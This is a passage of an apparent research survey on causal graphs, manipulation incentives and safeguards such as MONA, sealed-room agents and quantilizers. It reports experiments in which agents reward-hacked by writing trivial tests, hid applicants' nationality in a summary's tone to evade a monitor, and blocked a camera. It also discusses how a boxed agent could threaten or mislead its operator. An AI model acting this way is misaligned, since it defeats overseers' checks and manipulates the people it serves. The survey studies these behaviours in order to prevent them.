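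Evidence from deployed products is thinner. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained reward models on users' thumbs up. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so the models learned to favour flattery. The developers decided these signals were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies. OpenAI has also withdrawn updates that made its models overly flattering. *Position* (2026) cites this as a sign that optimising narrowly for short-term approval can undermine trust.

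### Studies that measured influence without training on approval

Other studies examine whether sycophancy and persuasion work on real people, but none trained a model on people's approval. These studies can show that an agent would benefit from flattery or misleading claims, but not that training would teach it to use them.

Experiments support the trust example's assumption that flattery raises trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants considered a sycophantic model more capable, reliable and moral. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes. Participants also rated sycophantic models as less biased, so a designer can't rely on users' impressions to tell earned trust from trust produced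 by flattery.

Warmth can also reduce accuracy when nobody asks for flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models directly to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief along with the question.

In the largest of the persuasion studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

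The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

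AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come largely from how much they can say. When they were limited to the length and speed of human messages, their factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

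The evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is indirect. Debaters who practised against the AI system made 54% more claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. If the claims do persuade people, though, approving a path for factual information would not be enough to keep an agent honest. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so an agent rewarded for changing minds would choose whichever were easier to produce, as in the trust example.

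When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore seems to have a small lasting effect, though an assistant that people use every day could renew it many times.

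Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure how a model influences people separately from the effect it has on them. A designer would need to do this to split an approved path. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read information cards, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same goal but was told not to deceive people or make anything up.

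How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people. In the policy studies, both versions influenced people more than the information cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. In the investment studies, the manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing beliefs more. A designer can therefore count tactics to learn how an agent tries to influence people, but not to learn how much of the resulting change those tactics caused. A path-specific objective would need that figure to withhold the right amount of reward.

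## How far a causal graph can be checked

A designer who suspects that a graph omits a way for the agent to influence people can look for evidence in the agent's behaviour, in records of its users, or in experiments. These can expose mistakes in the graph but cannot show that it is complete.

### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a software company selects job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, because skilled engineers tend to contribute more. Applicants find out and start contributing more. If contributing builds skill, the company's rule encourages them to become better engineers. If skill leads to contributions but not the reverse, the rule only encourages them to look like better engineers. The company's records of past applicants can fit either causal graph.

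Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this example to introduce a theorem. It concerns a procedure that always finds a rule giving people a reason to improve some quality, or correctly reports that no such rule exists. Someone who knew which variables were directly linked could use the procedure to find the direction of every link. To test the link between $X$ and $Y$, they would ask for a rule that improves $Y$ when people can change only $X$. The procedure would find one if $X$ affects $Y$ and report that none exists if $Y$ affects $X$. Observational data doesn't always reveal these directions, so no procedure could always succeed with such data alone. The proof assumes that wherever $X$ affects $Y$, some change to $X$ would raise $Y$ on average.

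This theorem is about how people respond to a rule, not about an AI agent's own incentives. Everitt and colleagues leave extending it to other kinds of incentive for future work.

Richens and Everitt could recover a causal graph from an agent's choices because their experimenter changed the environment in many ways. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an agent's choices reveal about its causal beliefs when an observer sees fewer environments. In the paper's example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments turn out for ordinary patients, and must choose one for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The table gives the probability of a good outcome, calculated from two causal models in the paper.

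| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fixed blood pressure, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fixed blood pressure, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An observer who has only watched the AI treat ordinary patients can't tell which model it uses, so they can't predict how it will treat the new ones. Knowing the graph wouldn't help, because both models have the same graph and differ only in their functions.

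Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an agent believes that its decision would have had a different value if the person had belonged to another group. When utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent's behaviour leaves a range of possible differences exactly 1 wide, which always includes zero. A path-specific objective depends on a similar hypothetical, in which the same user sees the same post but has a different opinion, so we should not expect behaviour alone to show whether an agent values a post for its effect on opinions. Observing the agent in more environments or adding causal assumptions narrows the possibilities, but those assumptions are what the designer wanted to check.

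### Two graphs that fit the same records

Data on users leave a similar ambiguity, even when the designer chooses posts at random. Suppose 100 users see a persuasive post, with these results:

| | Clicked | Did not click |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed | 40 | 10 |
| Opinion unchanged | 10 | 40 |

In one account, a post changes the opinions of half the users, and 80% of those users then click, compared with 20% of the rest. In another, half the users click because the post's topic interests them, and 80% of them change their minds after reading the linked article, compared with 20% of those who don't click. Both accounts produce the same table of clicks and opinion changes, so a larger sample would make the table more precise without showing which account is correct.

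The persuasive post scores differently under the two accounts. Suppose a plain post gets 30 clicks per 100 users and never changes an opinion. With opinions held at their baseline, the persuasive post gets 20 clicks under the first account, so the agent prefers the plain post. Under the second account, opinions have no effect on clicks, so the persuasive post gets 50 and the agent prefers it. A designer who wrongly adopted the second graph would see no incentive to change opinions and would leave the agent's reward for changing them in place.

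Researchers call graphs Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among their variables. Both graphs here have an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence, and either can fit any table of data. The designer could settle this case by recording opinions after users see the post but before they can click, because the click can't have caused any change recorded by then. The order is harder to establish for states such as trust and habitual use, which may build up together over months.

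### Looking for an effect that the graph rules out

A graph makes a testable prediction when it has no direct arrow from the action to the outcome. Suppose a designer believes that posts affect subscription renewals only by making users satisfied with the service. The designer can test this in four steps:

1. Randomly assign users to the old posts or the new ones.
2. Record every variable through which the graph says posts affect renewals, which here is only satisfaction.
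3. Record who renews.
4. Compare renewal rates between the two groups among users with the same level of satisfaction.

If the graph is right and nothing else interferes, the rates in step 4 should be equal. A difference suggests that posts also affect renewals in some other way, such as by making people afraid of missing out.

*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) develops a version of this test that can handle many variables at once and performs well in simulations with a few thousand observations. The paper shows that the test checks two claims together: that the recorded variables carry the whole effect, and that no unmeasured factor influences both those variables and the outcome. If the test finds a difference, either claim could be false.

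Testing the second claim can produce a false alarm. Suppose half of all users have plenty of free time. The old posts satisfy only those users, while the new posts satisfy everyone. The probability of renewing is 0.2, plus 0.3 for a satisfied user, plus 0.2 for a user with free time. Posts affect renewal only through satisfaction. Among satisfied users, everyone who saw the old posts has free time, so their renewal rate is 0.7. Only half of those who saw the new posts have free time, so their rate is 0.6. This difference of 0.1 suggests an omitted route from posts to renewal, but none exists.

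*Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) describes a test that allows for hidden factors of this kind. Its simplest form assumes that the treatment moves the recorded variable in only one direction, so anyone satisfied with the old posts would also be satisfied with the new ones. Under this assumption, if the new posts affect renewal only through satisfaction, they cannot raise the share of users who are dissatisfied but renew anyway. In the example, this share falls from 0.10 to 0. They also cannot lower the share who are satisfied and renew, which rises from 0.35 to 0.60. The shares who don't renew also move in the permitted directions, so the test raises no false alarm.

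Kwon and Roth apply the test to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men accept women working outside the home. Researchers corrected this belief for some of the men, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-search service. Months later, the informed men's wives were more likely to have applied for jobs than the other men's wives. If sign-ups explained the whole effect, the information should not have raised the share of women who applied without the service, but it did, and the difference was statistically significant. Kwon and Roth estimate that the information led to applications from at least 11% of the women whose husbands would not have signed them up either way.

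In a second experiment, therapy for new mothers in Pakistan improved their economic outcomes. Its researchers suggested two explanations: more grandmothers living in the home and better relationships with husbands. Kwon and Roth could reject the claim that either explanation alone accounted for the whole effect, but not the claim that the two together did. They caution that there may still be other mechanisms. Huber and colleagues tested a stricter joint claim and rejected it in both experiments, but their test can't distinguish an omitted mechanism from a hidden common cause.

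### What the test cannot detect

The most serious limit on checking a recommender's graph is that it already has a direct arrow from posts to clicks, so posts should affect clicks even among users with the same opinions. The designer can't tell from such an effect whether part of it comes from anxiety.

The designer could test for anxiety by showing users randomly chosen posts and measuring how anxious they become. That would be good evidence about one route of influence, but only a designer who had already thought of anxiety would run the test.

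The comparison also needs users in both groups with the same recorded values, and the earlier anxiety example had none. Kwon and Roth's bounds have the same limit, because they can detect an omitted effect only in people for whom the treatment doesn't change the recorded variable.

Omitted effects can also cancel. Suppose a post makes users anxious, which raises clicks by 0.04, and also annoys them, which lowers clicks by 0.04. The test finds no remaining effect, however many users it includes. An agent that later learns to alarm people without annoying them can gain the full 0.04. Huber and colleagues rule out exact cancellation by assuming faithfulness, which means that any causal link between two variables leaves a statistical dependence between them.

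Huber and colleagues also assume no interference between people, so their test is not designed to find routes from one user to another. The test covers only outcomes that people actually had, so it can't detect a fault that would appear only if, for example, someone whose satisfaction rose had instead stayed dissatisfied. They think such faults are unlikely in most applications, but path-specific objectives score actions on hypothetical outcomes of this kind.

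### How much data a designer needs

Small effects require large experiments. To compare click rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two groups of equal size, the standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists.

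| Click rates to distinguish | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.200 and 0.220 | about 6,500 |
| 0.200 and 0.202 | about 630,000 |

Detecting an effect ten times smaller requires an experiment about a hundred times larger, yet an agent that chooses posts for millions of users could still benefit from the smaller effect. Comparing only users with the same recorded values also requires a larger experiment. If a fifth of each group holds a certain opinion, detecting the larger effect among the users who hold it takes about 32,500 people per group.

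Testing can miss a route that an agent seldom uses. If the agent uses it with probability $p$ in each episode, the chance of seeing no use in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of one use in 10,000 episodes, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 episodes, so a designer who observes no use in that many can exclude that rate or any higher one with 95% confidence. But an agent that ran a million episodes a day could still use the route nearly 100 times a day. The calculation assumes that observers recognise every use. If they miss half, they need about 60,000 episodes with no observed use.

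Clean episodes are evidence only about the policy that produced them. In the AISI tests, five models took no unsanctioned actions against real people, and someone who had examined only those five would have seen no sign that the route existed. A route that requires more planning or persuasive skill than an agent has may never appear in its tests, but may appear as soon as the developer trains a more capable agent. Randomised experiments have the same limitation, because an experiment on ten prepared posts is informative about those ten, but an agent that writes its own posts can produce untested ones.

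### Testing a whole graph

Most causal graphs with several variables leave out many arrows, and each missing arrow implies a testable independence. For example, a variable should be independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. A designer can check all these predictions against the data and count how many fail.

The statistical tests make mistakes at rates that depend on the data, so even a correct graph will fail some of them, and it is hard to know how many failures to tolerate. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares a graph with copies of itself that have the variables' names randomly swapped. The method rejects the graph unless the graph fails fewer tests than almost all of the copies.

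Researchers compared causal graphs with shuffled copies of the same graphs on three real datasets, using graphs considered roughly correct. The data contradicted 8% of the graph's predictions for proteins in immune cells, 22% for a cloud computing system and 50% for cars' fuel consumption. All three graphs still did significantly better than their shuffled copies.

The method is better at catching graphs with many errors than graphs with few. When Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who left out, reversed or invented arrows, the method rejected graphs for the real datasets if they had at least half as many errors as true arrows. For the protein graph, which has 19 arrows, that is about ten errors. A graph with one missing route to a person could easily pass. Eulig and colleagues describe a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)".

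Before this comparison, the method checks whether a graph is falsifiable by counting how many shuffled copies are Markov equivalent to it. The recommender's graph of posts, opinions and clicks fails this check because it has an arrow between every pair of variables. Every shuffled copy is therefore equivalent to it, and no pattern of independence could contradict it.

*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) tests graphs using unusual events instead. A weak outlier rarely causes a strong one, so a graph is suspect if extreme events in it repeatedly follow from mildly unusual ones. The paper reports that its tests control false alarms and have power against a broad class of incorrect graphs. Some versions need only a score for how unusual each variable is on its own, but their control of false alarms is guaranteed only if no two variables in the graph are joined by more than one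 path, ignoring the arrows' directions. The recommender's graph doesn't meet this condition, because it joins posts to clicks both directly and through opinions.

Designers can also ask a language model to propose a graph. A model trained on a wide range of text might suggest a link the designer overlooked, such as alarming posts causing anxiety. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) combines language models with constraint-based discovery, which infers arrows from independences in data. If a designer then tests the resulting graph against those same independences, a good result is only weak evidence that the graph is correct. Eulig and colleagues warn about this problem for discovery algorithms in general. On the protein data, two of the three algorithms they tried produced graphs that were not significantly better than shuffled copies.

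It is also difficult to measure how well language models propose graphs, because a model may have read the published graph for a well-known dataset, and a high score could reflect memory rather than causal judgement. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for new tests. Even without good accuracy figures, a designer can use a model's suggestions as a list of routes to investigate, since wrongly adding an arrow usually does less harm than omitting one. But a route's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

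### How strong an omitted influence would have to be

If no test can rule out an omitted influence, a designer can use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong it would have to be to change the agent's choice. Researchers have used this method since the early debates over whether smoking causes lung cancer. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies it to counterfactual fairness, a guarantee that depends on a causal graph, as a path-specific objective does. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as another race.

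Their first example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, both of which race may influence. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the assumed graph, in which race affects earlier grades and test scores, and earlier grades affect test scores. Everything else that affects them appears as two independent error terms.
2. Train a predictor that uses only the error terms. If the graph is right, race does not affect them, so the predictor is fair.
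3. Fit a second model in which the two error terms have a correlation $p$, as they would if some unmeasured factor affected both.
4. Use the second model to work out what each student's grades and scores would have been if the student had been of another race, and run the predictor on the results.
5. Measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the two predictions, and repeat for other values of $p$.

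The designer can also work backwards by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the smallest $p$ that produces it, and asking experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues treat the correlation as something the data generally don't determine, so this step needs expert judgement.

In the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably with even a small correlation and then changed only gradually over most of the range. At every correlation tested, it stayed below that of two ordinary predictors that ignored the causal graph, so the imperfect graph was still useful. With more than two variables, the number of combinations to try grows exponentially, so the search for the worst case uses optimisation, as demonstrated on a survey of UK health service staff.

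A designer can apply the same reasoning to manipulation. Suppose a hand-written simulator protects opinion and scores an honest post 0.25 and a persuasive post 0.20. The designer plans to train the agent on real clicks, which will include any effect of anxiety. If the persuasive post makes a share $a$ of users anxious, and anxiety raises their click rate by $b$, the agent will switch to that post when $ab > 0.05$.

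| Share of users made anxious | Rise in their click rate needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 0.50 |
| 25% | more than 0.20 |
| 50% | more than 0.10 |

People who know the users might dismiss the first row but worry about the last. The earlier result was a similar threshold for measurement error instead of an omitted variable: a survey's reliability must exceed 0.8 to prevent manipulation.

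These thresholds cover only the errors that the designer thought to test. Kilbertus and colleagues, for example, add correlations between variables already in the graph but do not consider reversed arrows. A given margin is also less safe when the agent has more actions to choose from. Suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 persuasive posts, each scoring 0.05 less than the honest one in the simulator. Suppose also that the omitted effects on clicks are normally distributed and independent across posts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Each persuasive post then has a 0.6% chance of overcoming the margin, so about six of the 1,000 will, and an agent trained on real clicks will tend to find them.

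## Safeguards that rely less on the graph being right

No test can show that a causal graph is complete, so a designer may prefer safeguards that are more reliable when the graph is incomplete. One withholds reward for any effect on people that nobody has approved. Others make the agent ignore later consequences, isolate it from the outside world, or limit how hard it optimises. Each replaces the assumption of a complete graph with a different assumption and makes the agent less useful.

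### Protecting every human state by default

A path-specific objective usually protects the states that the designer lists and rewards effects through everything else. With a conservative graph, the designer instead treats every human state as delicate until someone has examined and cleared it, and the agent gets credit only for effects that pass through cleared variables.

To cover states that nobody listed, the designer also has to cut the direct arrow from action to reward, because that arrow absorbs their effects. Let $K$ stand for the cleared variables, $Z$ for the other listed ones and $f$ for a model that predicts reward. The designer scores an action $a$ as

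$$f(\bar a, K_a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

Only the cleared variables respond to $a$. The direct arrow and the protected variables behave as if the agent had taken the default action $\bar a$.

Suppose a language-learning app rewards its agent for each lesson a learner completes, and the agent's default action is to show a plain lesson. The designer included the learner's knowledge and confidence in the causal graph but didn't think of guilt.

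| Action | Route | Extra lessons completed | Extra score if only knowledge is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a worked example | knowledge | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Send encouragement | confidence | 0.3 | 0 |
| Make the learner feel guilty | guilt | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent with the ordinary objective makes learners feel guilty. If the designer clears only knowledge, the agent shows worked examples instead, even though guilt is not in the graph. It also has no incentive to encourage learners. If the app could combine a worked example with encouragement, learners would complete 0.7 extra lessons, so the designer gives up 0.3 of them. If the designer clears nothing, every action scores the same, which is the result Holtman expected from repeated cutting.

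The method still depends on the graph being right about routes into a cleared variable. Suppose learners who feel guilty practise more and therefore know more. Their knowledge rises after the guilt-inducing message, and the agent gets credit for it. Unlike a missing route into a protected variable, this one restores the incentive to induce guilt, because the designer lets the cleared variable respond. The model may also attribute the effects of guilt to knowledge, as it could attribute the effects of an inflated ranking to mace skills.

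Clearing a variable takes the same understanding of people that the designer lacked in the first place, but the designer needs it for fewer variables, and forgetting one now makes the system less useful rather than less safe. Learners are likely to complain about an app that never encourages them, but may not notice one that manipulates them. However, a company losing money on every uncleared variable will be tempted to clear some on weak evidence.

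*MONA* describes a similar difficulty with restricting an agent to approved actions. Such a restriction can work for an agent that manages workloads in a data centre, but open-ended settings usually offer many ways to do any given thing, which makes a safe boundary hard to draw.

### Ignoring later consequences

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives an action no credit for the rewards that follow it. So that the agent can still learn useful long plans, an overseer estimates how much each action will help later on. Training adds this approval, $r^A$, to the immediate reward, $r^I$:

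$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Suppose an assistant could get a user to use it more next month by making them dependent on it this week. MONA doesn't count next month's use when scoring this week's replies, so the designer doesn't need to know how dependence develops, or even that it can. The designer only needs to know which rewards the training code adds together. As with any myopic method, the incentive to create dependence would return if a developer then chose between trained models by long-term use.

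The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the problem, and for writing code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

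The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They think this subtly affected learning.

In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average without using nationality was

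$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

MONA agents scored about 0.4. Ordinary agents scored higher and were rarely penalised by the monitor, but they had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for applicants of one nationality, then decide based on the tone of the summary. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinary agents' performance but not the MONA agents'.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can do better by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned this trick, but MONA agents did not. MONA training also removed the habit from an agent that already blocked the camera every time.

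Approval has to be based on a prediction made without seeing the action's results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Similarly, a manager who approved posts only after seeing next month's user numbers would reward whatever had raised them, including manipulation through routes nobody had listed.

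MONA's main weakness is that an agent can still gain reward by influencing the overseer. The paper's graphical analysis shows an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a human rater expect good results from a bad action. Flattery that earns reward within a single step also still works, and the researchers state that MONA cannot solve this kind of sycophancy.

In MONA's defence, the designer knows about this route. The agent gains nothing by trying to influence the overseer over many steps, since later approvals don't count. The overseer can also be a research team that spends much longer on each judgement than live use would allow. But delegating the judgement has its own risks. If the overseer ran a prediction market on the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without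 knowing why it worked.

The researchers removed an incentive but did not prove that an agent will never carry out a long, harmful plan. The agent could take the first step because it happens to score well on its own, and then exploit the result. The researchers advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. MONA can still improve on human performance. The researchers prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of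 early 2025 and did not recommend using it on them.

### Making the missing arrows true

A designer can also leave an arrow out of the graph and build the system so that the omitted effect cannot happen. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises reward for the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

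The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards can no longer change. So no path runs from the agent's action through the outside world to the reward it is maximising. This holds whether the outside world contains maintainers to pressure, friends who pass on posts or other AI systems.

Cohen and colleagues propose a glass room inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. They consider the design affordable for a nation or a large company.

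Even a perfect room does not determine what the agent will try to do, because the agent plans with a learned model. The reward could be the number the operator types in one model and the number stored in a memory cell of the computer in another. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen. An agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't necessarily behave nicely just because its causal influence diagram has "nice" properties.

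To steer the agent away from such models, they penalise the memory a model needs to predict events during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ units of this memory has a prior probability proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Models can use unlimited memory between episodes, so they can compute what has happened outside then.

A world model is benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the same episode. The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. Under this assumption, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

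The evidence for the assumption is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. For each of ten simulated environments, they looked at the smallest neural network among agents that performed above average. The network's widest layer had 8 to 24 units in environments with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two environments with 24 state variables. This suggests that larger environments need larger models, but it doesn't test whether adding the outside world to an accurate model of one room always takes more memory.

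The agent settles on benign models only eventually, which is also a serious limitation. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about the period before that. One is that the agent will quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, which should discourage plans that involve the outside world. The paper also says the algorithm is not practical.

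The operator can still be manipulated. The agent has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct, and it might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can learn from a wrong answer. The operators could, for example, ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. They also argue that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving. These replies are reasonable about catastrophe but weaker about manipulation, because an operator who doesn't realise the agent has misled them has no reason to hold back.

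The design also suits only tasks that a person in a room can judge. A recommender, for example, can't do its job in isolation because it has to reach users. Less extreme isolation is more practical. AISI could have removed the route to the open-source maintainer by running its hacking tests offline, though it would have had to supply every tool in advance.

### Sampling instead of maximising

A quantilizer searches less hard for the highest score than a maximiser does, so it is less likely to choose an action whose score is wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

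The designer starts with a trusted base distribution $P$ over actions, such as the posts human editors would write. The quantilizer ranks these actions by predicted utility and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, it samples from the top 1% of the posts the editors would write.

A short derivation shows how much harm this can cause. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the base distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$ and reduces the others to zero. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then $Q(a) \le P(a)/q$ for every action $a$. Let $c(a)$ be the expected cost of an action, which can be anything that is never negative. Then

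$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[c]}{q}.$$

If several actions tie at the threshold, the designer can divide the remaining probability among them in proportion to $P$, and the inequality still holds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this rule in its definition.

The derivation doesn't use a causal graph, so it applies whether the harm comes from anxiety, a reader's friends or a route nobody has imagined. Sampling also doesn't add an incentive to keep people's preferences from changing, whereas an impact penalty does.

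Suppose one in 1,000 of the editors' posts manipulates readers, and each such post does 1 unit of harm. The base distribution's expected harm is 0.001, so with $q = 0.01$ the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if every manipulative post scores in the top 1%, because a tenth of the posts in that group would then be manipulative. A maximiser might choose a manipulative post every time.

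The bound becomes useless if the agent quantilizes separately at each of several steps. Suppose a plan has three steps, each of which the editors would take 1% of the time. They would carry out the whole plan once in a million attempts, but an agent that samples from the top 1% at each step could carry it out every time. The factor is therefore $100^3$, or a million, and the bound on the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 1,000. Manipulating someone has a cost of only 1, so the bound would hold even if the agent did it every time.

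The designer can avoid the multiplication by sampling complete three-step plans and choosing from the best 1% of them, which keeps the factor at 100. But the agent will usually perform worse, because it selects from the top 1% only once for the whole plan instead of once at each step.

Finding a trustworthy base distribution is harder. If a designer used an existing recommender's posts and 5% of them manipulated readers, the bound at $q = 0.01$ would be 5, which is again useless. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 0.1, the designer would have to sample from the best half of the posts, which is hardly optimising. The bound also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. An alarming post may do little harm when one editor occasionally publishes it, but much more when an agent sends similar posts to millions of people who talk to each other.

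Choosing at random among good options can also help when an agent's reward signal is sometimes false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that cannot tell which states report a false reward. Suppose 1,000 states each report a reward of at least 0.8, but 100 of them are corrupt, with a true reward of 0. A maximiser might stay in a corrupt state forever and get no true reward. An agent that divides its time equally among all 1,000 gets at least $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ on average, whichever 100 are corrupt. The designer needs an upper limit on the number of corrupt states but doesn't need to know which ones they are. According to the paper, its general bound can be much weaker when agents can spend only a little time in high-reward states.

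### Staying close to a reference policy

Chatbot developers already limit optimisation in a related way. During reinforcement learning, they penalise a model for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the same model before that training. The standard penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities for responses differ.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain when such a penalty protects the outcome people really care about. Let $R$ be the true reward, which nobody can write down, and $\tilde R$ the reward used in training. The two have a correlation $r$ greater than zero across the situations that the reference policy encounters. Let $G$ and $\tilde G$ be the trained policy's gains over the reference policy in true reward and training reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Their theorem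 states that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy by comparing how often each reaches a given state and takes a given action there. It grows quickly if the trained policy often does things the reference policy rarely does. The theorem doesn't apply if the trained policy does anything the reference policy never does.

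For a quantilizer that makes a single choice, $\chi^2$ is $1/q - 1$, and optimising harder can weaken the guarantee. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and training rewards that are normally distributed under the reference policy.

| Fraction sampled | Gain in training reward | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.50 |
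| Best 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 |

Sampling from the best 10% guarantees a slightly higher true reward than sampling from the best half. Sampling from the best 1% raises the training reward further, but the theorem no longer rules out a large fall in true reward.

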